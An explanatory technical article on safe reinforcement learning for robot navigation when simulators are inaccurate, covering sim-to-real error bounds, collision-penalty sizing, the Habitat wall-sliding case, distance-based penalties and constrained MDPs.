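# Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation When the Simulator Is Wrong: Collision Penalties, Constraints and Domain Randomisation

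## The navigation task and the errors of the simulator

Safe reinforcement learning for robot navigation trains robots, by trial and error, to reach a destination without hitting anything. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out motion commands, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards the commands that score well. The robots include warehouse vehicles, legged inspection robots and drones.

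A robot learning by trial and error in a real building breaks things, so nearly all of the training happens in simulators, which are cheap, run faster than real time and can simulate thousands of robots at once. But every simulator is inaccurate in some way. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), warns that a controller can do very well in simulation purely by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, and that moving it to a real robot can then endanger people nearby. The standard methods for preventing collisions are all applied in the simulator, so their value depends on how the simulator is wrong and how its errors affect what the controller learns.

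### A robot in a cluttered room

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sets out a simple version of the task. A small wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, has to follow a 10-metre route through tightly packed obstacles, with walls on three sides so that it cannot go around them. It succeeds if it gets close enough to the goal within a time limit without a collision. The benchmark has 300 courses with fixed obstacles, 100 with small boxes moving at random, and 100 with two walls that slide in opposite directions, where the robot must decide whether to pass or wait.

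The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the robot's position and heading, whether it has just hit something, and the location of every obstacle. The *action* is a forward speed and a turning speed. The *reward* is the score for each step. Here the robot earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 1 point for each metre it gets closer, and loses 4 points for a collision, so a run that reaches the goal without a collision scores about 30. A *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the robot observes into an action.

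The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value.

If the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state, the problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). A policy that received the full state could ignore everything earlier in the run.

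The Jackal's policy receives an *observation* rather than the full state. The observation consists of the direction and distance of the goal, plus a scan from a lidar, a sensor that sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. The scan does not show a box hidden behind another box. For this reason, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) treats lidar navigation as a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, in which the observation does not reveal the full state. The ideal policy for a POMDP acts on a *belief*, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. Few navigation systems compute a belief. Many instead feed the last few readings into a neural network, though these may not be enough. In *NavRL++*, a training system for drones and four-legged robots, Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026) write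 the problem as a plain MDP whose "state" consists of sensor-derived measurements, with two seconds of history for the robot's own motion and for moving obstacles.

A simulator of the room is a second POMDP, with its own transition probabilities and sensor model. *Model error* means any difference between the simulated problem and the real one. The *sim-to-real gap* is the effect of that difference on a policy's results. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy can transfer well even from a plainly inaccurate simulator, provided the policy is robust to the differences.

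### Four kinds of model error

The first group of errors involves dynamics and delay. Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded force at once, but real motors lag, and they weaken as the battery voltage drops. *NavRL++* allows for sensor data that arrive up to 0.1 seconds late, commands that take up to another 0.04 seconds, and a speed controller up to 40% weaker or stronger than its nominal setting. Across that last range, the time the robot needs to approach a commanded speed varies from about 0.3 to 1.1 seconds. *EIDA* (2026), a study of the mismatch between commanded and executed motion, uses a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second. At that speed, with both delays at their maximum, a robot travels 28 centimetres before a new sensor reading can affect its motion.

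Simulators also model sensors imperfectly. A simulated lidar traces a thin ray to the nearest surface and returns the distance, but a real beam spreads out, and its return depends on the surface's material and the angle at which the beam strikes it. Simulators commonly add random noise of a fixed size, whereas Aljalbout and colleagues describe real noise as dependent on range and surface and correlated over time. This correlation matters for safety because persistent errors, unlike independent ones, do not average out over a few scans. Software that detects moving obstacles also misses some, so Xu, Jin and Shimada delete 30% of detected moving obstacles during training, a figure they call a conservative estimate based on the real failure rate.

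The simulator can also get the layout of the scene wrong. Simulated rooms tend to be tidy and built from simplified shapes. A table stored as a solid box is easy to avoid, but a real lidar mounted near the floor may detect only four thin legs and miss the tabletop. The set of rooms can be wrong too. *Physical AI* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, distinguishes the case where every simulated object behaves correctly but training never covered the objects or starting positions that the robot meets.

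Other moving agents, such as people, are probably the hardest part to simulate correctly. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) lists other agents with unknown dynamics and plans as a source of uncertainty. Simulated people mostly follow fixed paths or simple reaction rules. In the *NavRL++* simulator, moving obstacles travel at random speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second and change direction at random intervals of up to two seconds. This is a reasonable way to generate varied motion, but it models pedestrians poorly. If the simulated people always step aside, a policy can learn to drive straight at them.

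These errors need different fixes, and some are much easier to find than others. To find errors in the dynamics, *Physical AI* recommends replaying the same sequence of commands in the simulator and on the hardware and comparing the responses. Pedestrian behaviour has no equivalent test, because a pedestrian may react differently the second time.

### Why small errors add up

A moving robot operates in a closed loop. Each command changes the robot's position, which changes the next sensor reading and so the next command. An error at one step therefore changes the conditions for every later step.

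One measure of the simulator's error is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state is at most e. If e = 0.001, which most engineers would consider very accurate, the probability of any event at the next step differs between the simulator and reality by at most 0.1 percentage points.

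Now run the simulated robot and the real one side by side from the same start. Two distributions at distance e share at least 1 − e of their probability, so one can pair the random draws in such a way that two robots in the same state stay together at the next step with probability at least 1 − e. After H steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − e)^H. One robot can collide while the other does not only if they have separated, so the two collision probabilities differ by at most

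1 − (1 − e)^H.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the central step, that after each time step the overlap between the two state distributions is at least 1 − e times its previous value. For e = 0.001 and H = 500, the formula gives 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percentage points. At ten commands a second, 500 steps is 50 seconds of driving.

A policy that never collides in simulation can still collide in 39% of real 500-step runs. This would happen if the simulator had no cables but the real room had a loose one, and at each step there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a wheel would catch on it and throw the robot into a shelf.

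Reinforcement learning usually works with discounted totals, and the corresponding result is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Take a reward between 0 and 1 per step, identical in both worlds. The expected discounted total of any fixed policy then differs between simulator and reality by at most

γe / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other from the later reward that an error can affect. The lemma also holds for a safety signal, such as one that equals 1 at every step in contact with an obstacle.

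The classic form is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.999 and e = 0.001 it allows a difference of 999, when the largest possible total is 1,000. Lobel and Parr trace the slack to double counting, since the older proof lets the simulator misplace the same probability over and over. Their replacement, again for identical rewards, is

γe / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γe)),

which gives about 500 in the same case. They also construct a pair of MDPs that reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. A policy that is optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best real-world policy by at most twice this amount. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this kind of bound to simulators whose sensor readings are wrong as well.

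These bounds describe the worst case and are not forecasts. They allow for every error pushing the robot towards failure, whereas a robot that drifts towards a wall normally measures a shorter distance and steers away. Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If two deterministic simulators place the robot a millimetre apart, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and the bound then excludes no outcome. Nor can anyone measure e across every state of a real building. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that even high accuracy at each step does not by itself make a long run safe.

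*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) tested a policy that steers a medical instrument through blood vessels. It succeeded in 81% of simulated runs and 23% of runs in a physical model. The successful physical runs were still fast, so the researchers suggested that the policy could still steer locally in the physical model but small errors accumulated over a long route. They offer this as one possible interpretation, and a single difficult stretch of vessel might produce similar overall results.

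Raw success rates can also mislead in the other direction. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026), a policy for an industrial mobile robot, trained only on ordinary simulated images, reached its goal in 72.0% of trials in a digital replica of one scenario and 54.8% in the real facility. A second policy, whose training images a generative model had made more realistic, succeeded in 71.0% of trials in the replica and 83.3% in the facility. The replica varied more widely than the facility did, so the researchers caution against comparing simulated and real rates directly. Comparing the two policies in the same real facility is more trustworthy.

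### Why training makes the errors worse

So far the policy has been fixed in advance. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the simulation lemma with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, in place of the worst-case e. An error in a corner where the policy never goes then adds nothing to the bound, but training determines where the policy goes and therefore which errors count.

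Choosing the policy with the lowest simulated collision rate tends to make it look safer than it is, even if the simulator's errors are random and average to zero. Suppose 100 policies would each collide in 5% of real runs, and the simulator's estimates of their collision rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The chosen policy will have a simulated collision rate of about 2.5%, but it will still collide in 5% of real runs.

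In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) consider a simulator whose physical parameters, such as masses and friction, are sampled at random from the range of possible worlds. On average, the best score on the samples is at least as high as the best score any policy could achieve across the whole range, even when the parameter errors are not biased in either direction. They call this gap the *simulation optimisation bias*.

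Reinforcement learning goes further than picking from a list, because it changes the policy in whatever direction raises the simulated score, and a flaw in the simulated physics can make that score rise very steeply. *The Open Ant* (2026), on a legged research robot, reports an early case of a behaviour that scored highly in simulation but that the physical robot could not reproduce. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), on a robotic fish, states the general point that "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward." The paper adds that its experiments do not prove this, since none of them ran an unconstrained policy on the fish.

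*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural-network simulators that predicted the motion of a four-legged robot. The auditors rebuilt these simulators from 10,000 rows of recorded walking. The rebuilt simulators accurately predicted held-out recordings, but none of the recordings contained falls. When the auditors trained policies inside the simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes of the physics test. The states and commands in the learned simulators' episodes were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a reference policy. Training had led the policies to states and commands that the recordings did not cover, where the simulators predicted almost no falls. A navigation simulator built only from recordings of collision-free drives would likewise have no data on collisions,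 and testing it against more such drives would not reveal the problem.

More detailed physics does not necessarily make a simulator better for training. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) compared levels of physical detail for camera-based navigation, using three different legged robots and two simulators, and found that more detailed physics gave worse results. This was partly because policies overfitted to inaccuracies in that physics. The detailed simulation was also slower, which left less practice for the same amount of computing, so the result does not show that detail is harmful in itself.

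### The robots that slid along walls

In the best-known case in navigation, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether a better score in Habitat, a popular indoor simulator, predicted better performance on a real robot. They trained nine policies in simulation, scanned a 6.5-by-10-metre laboratory room in three obstacle arrangements, and ran the same routes in the scan and with a real wheeled robot, 810 runs in all. They then computed the correlation between simulated and real results across the nine policies.

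The correlation between success rates in simulation and on the robot was 0.18. Nearly every policy was close to perfect in simulation, but results on the robot varied widely. A second measure, which also gives credit for short paths, had a correlation of 0.603.

Much of the trouble came from how the simulator, Habitat, handled collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat slid it along the wall instead of stopping it, a common default in game engines because it feels smooth to a human player. The scoring software measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall. The policies learned to take these shortcuts, but the real robot couldn't, because its bump sensors forced it to stop at the first contact.

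Kadian's team turned sliding off and searched for the simulator settings that best matched reality. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path-length measure. Of the 36 pairs of policies, the simulator ranked five in the wrong order, down from nine.

The fix improved the simulator's predictions but not the policies themselves, because the team changed only the simulator used for testing and did not retrain the nine policies. The study does not isolate the harm of training with sliding on. By the path-length measure, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real robot, against 0.55 for the other six, although the single best policy, at 0.74, had trained without it. The two groups also differed in how much motion noise they trained with. The improved correlations are probably somewhat inflated by a smaller case of the same optimisation bias, since the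 team picked the best of 22 simulator settings using the same nine policies in the same room.

The match was fragile. In the same experiments, deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned room cut the correlation by 23%. The obstacles were tall cardboard boxes, which were easy for both lidar and camera to detect. The team noted that tables and chairs have only narrow supports at the lidar's height.

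*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) later applied this lesson by switching sliding off from the start. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) still lists short cuts through impassable space among the ways a policy can overfit to its simulator. A simulator can also miss dangers even when the policy does not exploit its errors. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), 28 disturbances that looked harmless in simulation made the physical robot leave its permitted area.

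### Three places to intervene

Each of the three common methods changes a different part of the training problem. A *collision penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when the robot hits something or comes too close. A *constrained MDP* leaves the reward unchanged and requires the policy to keep the expected total of a separate safety cost at or below a limit. *Domain randomisation* changes the training distribution by drawing the physics, sensors or scenes at random from chosen ranges, so that a trick that works in only one version of the simulator no longer earns a high average reward.

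Penalties and limits on expected cost are weaker safeguards than they may sound. Brunke and colleagues rank safety requirements in three levels: constraints that hold in every run, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the method only encourages. They put both penalties and limits on expected cost in the lowest level. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, add that a policy can satisfy its cost limit in the simulator and violate it in the real environment. They also write that domain randomisation shrinks this gap but does not certify that a given policy is safe in a given place.

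Any of the three methods might have helped with the sliding robots. Habitat registered the contacts, so a penalty or a cost limit could have discouraged them, and a simulator that sometimes stopped the robot on contact would have made sliding unreliable. The loose cable is harder to address, because in a simulator without cables the penalty never applies and the cost stays at zero. Randomisation helps only if its ranges happen to include something that acts like a cable.

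## Collision penalties in the reward

A collision penalty adds one number to the reward and changes nothing else about training. Choosing that number is the hard part. It determines how much a collision counts against everything else the robot is rewarded for, and during training it applies only to collisions that happen in the simulator.

### A typical reward

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, train wheeled and legged robots with a standard version. At each step the robot receives

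- +10 if it reaches the goal,
- −10 if it collides,
- c × (d_t − d_{t+1}) otherwise,

where d_t is the distance to the goal at step t and c is a scaling constant. The last line is the *progress term*. A robot that starts out moving at random almost never reaches the goal, so the goal bonus alone would give it very little to learn from.

Other systems use the same reward terms with different weights. *DenseCAvoid* (2020), a system for moving through crowds, gives 20 points for reaching the goal, 10 for each intermediate waypoint and 2.5 for each metre of progress, and subtracts 20 for a collision. It also subtracts points for sudden turns and for coming too close to an obstacle.

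That last item is a *distance-based* penalty, which starts before contact, whereas a *sparse* penalty applies only when the robot hits something. A sparse penalty can still depend on how bad the collision is. For example, *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation* (2024) subtracts 150 points for a collision at or above a set safe speed and 50 for a slower one. But under any sparse penalty, passing an obstacle at one millimetre scores the same as passing it at one metre, so if the reward also favours speed, the best path will often graze the obstacle.

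Most training set-ups also end the run at the first collision. This acts as a second penalty, because the robot loses any reward it could still have earned. But if the robot has only losses ahead of it, ending the run raises its score. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points at each step, to encourage it to finish quickly, and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot that wanders forever then loses 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points, so one that cannot find the goal scores better by crashing immediately, unless the collision penalty is more than 10 points.

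### How much risk a penalty allows

Take a goal bonus of 20, a discount factor of 0.99 and no progress term. The robot can reach the goal by a shortcut of 100 steps, with a probability p of colliding at step 50, or by a collision-free detour of 150 steps. A collision costs C points and ends the run. The expected discounted totals are

shortcut: (1 − p) × 20 × 0.99^100 − p × C × 0.99^50

detour: 20 × 0.99^150

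The detour is worth 4.43 points and a successful shortcut 7.32. With C = 4, the discounted penalty for a collision at step 50 is 2.42, so the two routes have the same expected return when 7.32 − 9.74p = 4.43, which gives p = 0.30. A policy that maximises this reward takes the shortcut whenever the chance of a collision is below about 30%.

Most of the deterrence comes from ending the run after a collision. If a collision ended the run but carried no penalty, the break-even risk would be 39.5%, so the 4-point penalty lowers it by only ten percentage points. If the robot could continue to the goal after a collision, the shortcut would be worth 7.32 − 2.42 = 4.90 points even if a collision were certain, which is still more than the detour is worth.

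Solving for the penalty gives

C = 4.78/p − 12.1.

The designer needs a penalty of about 466 to bring the break-even risk down to 1%, and about 4,770 to bring it down to 0.1%. No finite penalty brings it to zero. The break-even risk for a fixed penalty also depends on how much time the shortcut saves, which varies from one corridor to the next. If the detour took 110 steps instead of 150, the same 4-point penalty would make the robot avoid any shortcut with more than a 7% chance of collision.

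### When the simulator understates the risk

The training algorithm weighs the penalty against the simulated chance of a collision. Suppose the real chance on the shortcut is p but the simulator, perhaps because its obstacles are slightly too small, produces collisions k times less often. The penalty that makes the policy refuse the shortcut becomes

C = 4.78k/p − 12.1,

so it grows almost in proportion to the simulator's error. With a tenfold understatement, keeping the real risk below 1% takes a penalty of about 4,770. A designer who trusts the simulator and stays at 466 gets a policy that accepts a real risk of up to 10%.

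If k were known and the same everywhere, the designer could scale up the penalty to compensate. But a simulator may be accurate about walls and badly wrong about table legs, and a penalty large enough to correct for the table legs makes the robot far too cautious near walls. A larger penalty also doesn't help with a hazard missing from the simulator, like the loose cable, because the robot never hits it in simulation.

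### How large a penalty must be in theory

Some researchers have proved that a finite penalty can rule out collisions entirely, but they assume a deterministic environment, so their results do not contradict the example above.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if the robot has not yet collided but can no longer avoid a collision, such as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. Their main assumptions are that each action has exactly one possible outcome, and that every irrecoverable state leads to a collision within H steps. After a collision, the robot stays where it is and loses C points at every step from then on.

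The proof compares two extremes. A robot that takes an unsafe action can at best collect the maximum reward, r_max, for H steps before the losses begin. A robot that takes a safe action can at worst collect the minimum reward, r_min, forever. The safe action always wins if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 20, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty must exceed 2.11 points per step, equivalent to a single penalty of 211 points. This is an overestimate for navigation because it allows for the possibility that a robot that can no longer avoid a collision collects the goal bonus ten times before it crashes.

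In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) treat the case where the robot receives the penalty once. They prove that if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable. Such a policy also collects as much reward as any failure-free policy could, and raising the penalty further does not change that. The threshold contains a factor of 1/γ^T, where γ is the discount factor and T is the longest possible time between losing control and failing. For T = 100, this factor is 2.7 when γ is 0.99 but about 38,000 when γ is 0.9, because the lower discount factor gives almost no weight to a crash 100 steps away.

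The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. In one example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns points only for reaching its target state, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns a point whenever it is near the target height, regardless of its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite also earns points on trajectories that are bound to fail. A progress term in navigation has the same flaw, since it rewards a robot for speeding towards a wall until it hits.

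Three of the assumptions are hard to meet on a real robot. One is the absence of chance. Massiani and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions, a safe one worth nothing and a risky one worth a point but leading to failure. The designer permits a small risk, equivalent to choosing the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes the risky action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so the reward does not favour the one the designer wanted. They conclude that penalties alone are unsuited to tasks with a non-zero risk limit. Constrained training keeps the limit as a separate requirement and uses a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the penalty on risk during training.

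Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes in an appendix. They call an action unsafe if the lowest achievable chance of failure after it is at least p, and assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting formula gives a usable penalty only if qγ^H is greater than p. They also note that q cannot exceed p, so for non-negative rewards no penalty satisfies the condition as written.

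The proofs also require the exact optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis no longer holds for neural networks, which only approximate that policy, and they leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough.

The third assumption is that the dynamics are right. A threshold calculated for a simulator makes the policy safe in that simulator, but not necessarily on the real robot. Thomas and colleagues prove a version for imperfect models, in which the model predicts a set of possible next states and the policy plans for the worst of them. The result holds if the set always contains the true next state and the current state offers an action whose worst-case value is high enough. The proof does not cover their working algorithm, which averages over several learned models instead, because planning for the worst was too conservative and hampered exploration. There is good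 experimental evidence for that algorithm. In tests on four simulated bodies, it matched or beat the rewards of several other safe-learning methods with a fraction of the safety violations, though none of the tests was a navigation task.

### Penalties that researchers have actually used

Researchers seldom derive their penalties from any of this. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail. They used the publications' rewards to score two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten publications gave enough detail about their reward for this comparison, and seven of those nine rewards scored the crash higher than staying parked.

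Next they calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better than driving. For each reward, they found the mix of successful trips and trips ending in a crash halfway that scores the same as not driving, and converted it into kilometres per collision. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, the car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 before staying parked scored better.

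The same calculation applies to the robot with a goal bonus of 20. If we ignore discounting and assume a 10-metre route, driving is worthwhile with a penalty of 4 for a robot that collides once every 7 metres. Even with a penalty of 466, driving is worthwhile at one collision every 238 metres. A progress term offsets the penalty further. On the Jackal benchmark, a robot that crashes halfway along its 10-metre route scores 5 − 4 = 1, which is more than the 0 it would score by never moving.

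A bump from a slow indoor robot does much less harm than a car crash, so a small collision penalty may be defensible in a warehouse. But the driving researchers do not seem to have deliberately chosen how to weigh collisions against other goals. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. This is a particular problem when the simulator is wrong, because the penalty is then also tuned to the simulator's errors.

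### Robots that stay still

A much larger penalty, the obvious remedy, can stop the robot from learning to move. With a goal bonus of 20 and a penalty of 466, and again leaving out discounting, moving scores better than standing still only if the robot avoids collisions in 96% of its runs. Early in training, the policy collides in most runs, so standing still scores better and training pushes the policy towards it. Once the robot stops moving, it gathers no more experience of successful runs and can stay stuck.

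*OptLayer* (2017) shows both failures in one experiment with a simulated robot arm. With a penalty of 20 points, the arm never learned to avoid collisions. With a penalty of 1,000, it collided less but also explored less. *Trajectory First* (2025) reports a more extreme case from a task where a robot has to press a button. When the researchers sharply raised the collision penalty, an existing training method produced policies that never touched the button, with total rewards close to zero.

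Penalties for things other than collisions can cause the same problem. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot lost points for effort throughout the run and earned its main reward only at the end. It learned to stand and wait, then sprint for the target at the last moment. The researchers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target. A sudden sprint may well be more dangerous than a steady walk when a robot is among people.

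Several methods make a large penalty easier to learn with. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. *Trajectory First* begins with a separate phase that finds successful behaviour before the penalty can suppress it, and all of its policies still solved the button task. *ROSARL* (2023) replaces the hand-picked penalty with an estimate, updated during training, based on the lowest and highest rewards and values seen so far. In one of its tests, a simulated robot has to get around a large hazard. In all of these methods, the penalty still depends on collisions that the simulator produces.

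### What a small penalty did for RING

A small penalty can be useful if the policy is already competent. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained one policy to find household objects with many different robot bodies. The policy first imitated expert routes that a planner had drawn to keep clear of obstacles, then improved through reinforcement learning. The reward was 10 points for success, plus 1 point for each metre the robot came closer to the target than its previous closest distance, minus 0.01 points per step.

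The team then trained a second version with an added penalty of 0.1 points per collision, equal to the penalty for ten steps of delay. They compared the two versions on 2,000 random robot bodies in 2,000 simulated scenes.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 7.77% | 4.03% |
| Runs without any collision | 46.90% | 60.57% |
| Runs that reached the target | 67.62% | 66.33% |

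The small penalty cut the collision rate by almost half and lowered the success rate by about one percentage point. The expert routes probably helped, since the policy already kept its distance from obstacles and was in no danger of freezing. The simulator also helped, because a collision blocked the robot and wasted time, which reduced the reward even without the penalty. If the simulator had let the robot slide along walls, as Habitat did, much of that incentive to avoid collisions would have disappeared.

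However, nearly 40% of runs still included a collision. Eftekhar and colleagues suggest that many collisions may involve objects that never enter the camera's view. They also ran the policy on real robots, including the wheeled Stretch RE-1 and LoCoBot and the four-legged Unitree Go1, but those trials measured success at finding objects. They compared results with and without the penalty only in simulation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real robots.

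### Continuing after a collision

Wang and colleagues kept the collision penalty but stopped ending the run at every collision. If a robot moves to a new starting point each time it collides, it gets little practice in the tight spots where it collides most. In their method, the robot stays in the same scene and tries again until it has collided a set number of times. It still loses 10 points for each collision, and the learning algorithm still treats the collision as the end of the run when it calculates the value of the actions that led there.

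They trained each version ten times in a simple two-dimensional simulator and counted any collision during testing as a failure. Allowing two collisions per run raised the success rate from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unfamiliar one. It also reduced the training steps needed to reach each success milestone by at least 36.7%. Allowing 50 collisions gave worse results than stopping at the first, probably because the training data filled with near-identical failures of a robot stuck against the same obstacle.

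The real tests used two wheeled robots, a TurtleBot2 and a Scout Mini, and a four-legged Unitree Go2. The policy trained with two collisions per run reached its goals without hitting anything in four cluttered indoor scenes, whereas the conventionally trained policy got stuck or collided. Wang and colleagues describe these results as qualitative and give no success rates, so the results show that the policy can work on real hardware but not how reliably. The method helps the robot learn faster from the existing collision penalty, but it does not change the trade-off in the reward.

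### Paying for distance

Changing the shape of the penalty may do more than changing its size. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested this with a simulated Franka Panda, a fixed robot arm rather than a mobile robot. The arm had to reach a target past two pillars that it could not sense. The pillars were in nearly the same place in every run, so the arm could learn where they were, but it could not tell how thick they were. Hao trained it with pillars 3 centimetres in radius and tested it with pillars of up to 5.5 centimetres, which amounts to training in a simulator with the wrong obstacle size.

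The distance-based penalty is an *artificial potential field*, a cost that rises as the arm nears an obstacle. At a distance d from the pillar's surface, for d below 8 centimetres, the arm loses

1.5 × ((8 − d)/8)²

points per step. At 4 centimetres that is 0.375 points, compared with a time cost of 0.05 per step. Hao compared this with a penalty for contact alone, at its original size and at 25 and 50 times that size. In the table, a run counts as a safe success if the arm reaches the target without touching a pillar.

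| Reward | Contact penalty per step | Smallest gap in training conditions | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 5.5 cm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact only | 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Contact only | 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Contact only | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Contact and distance | 0.2 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The arm did about equally well under all four rewards with the pillars it had trained on, so a test in the training simulator would not have revealed the difference between the rewards. The arm penalised only for contact had learned to skim past the pillars, so it hit slightly thicker ones. Making the contact penalty 50 times larger helped only a little, because a path that misses a pillar by a centimetre gets no penalty.

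The wider margin made the arm's path about 19% longer. Doubling the weight of the distance penalty kept the arm from learning to reach the target in three of ten training runs, another case of the over-cautious failure. The experiment is also somewhat biased towards the distance penalty, because the simulated arm could pass through a pillar for a penalty of only 0.2 points per step in the basic version, and Hao did not test contact penalties above 10.

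This experiment does not show that the result carries over to mobile robots, but the reasoning does not depend on using an arm. A margin is a length, so a designer can compare it directly with some of the simulator's errors. Hao's arm had learned to keep 47.9 millimetres away from the pillars it trained on, so when their radius grew by 25 millimetres it still cleared them by an average of 22.9 millimetres. The robot that travels 28 centimetres before it can react to a new sensor reading would need a margin of at least that much, which would keep it out of many gaps it could fit through. Keeping a margin also requires knowing where the obstacles are. Hao's arm could learn to do so without sensing the pillars because they hardly moved between runs, but a robot in an unfamiliar building would have to sense the obstacles around it.

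## Limits on expected collisions: constrained Markov decision processes

A designer who uses a collision penalty chooses its size and finds out after training how often the robot collides. In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the designer instead specifies an acceptable level of collision risk, and the training algorithm determines the penalty. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

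### What the limit covers

A CMDP adds two things to an MDP: a *cost*, which the simulator reports at every step alongside the reward, and a *cost limit*, d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward among those for which

E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …] ≤ d,

where c_t is the cost at step t. A policy that exceeds the limit is ruled out however much reward it earns. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit, such as one for people and one for furniture.

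The meaning of d depends on how the designer defines the cost. Suppose the cost is 1 when the robot collides and 0 otherwise, a collision ends the run, and there is no discounting. The expected total cost is then the probability of a collision, and d = 0.05 allows collisions in up to 5% of runs. If the run continues after a collision, d limits the expected number of steps the robot spends in contact with an obstacle.

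Discounting weakens the limit. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the total, so a limit of 0.05 would allow 37% of runs to end in a collision at that step. The cost can have its own discount factor. It can also be left undiscounted whenever runs have a maximum length, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) do in their experiments in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*.

### Two routes to the goal

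Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a fast route or a slow one. The fast route earns an average reward of 10 and has a 10% chance of a collision. The slow route earns 6 and never leads to a collision. The designer allows collisions in at most 5% of runs.

A policy that takes the fast route with probability q earns 6 + 4q and collides with probability 0.1q. The best policy within the limit therefore has q = 0.5. It takes each route half the time, earns 8 and collides in exactly 5% of runs.

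No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. With a penalty of C points per collision, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.1C and the slow one 6. Below C = 40 the robot always takes the fast route, and above 40 it always takes the slow one. At exactly 40, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 6, so the expected return doesn't favour an even split over any other policy. Massiani and colleagues' example with a safe and a risky action, described earlier, has the same tie.

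The best policy for a CMDP may thus have to act at random, but the number of constraints limits how much randomness it needs. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a similar result for long-run averages, where K constraints require random choices in at most K states. With a single collision limit, a random choice between two actions in one state is enough, and in this example that state is where the routes divide.

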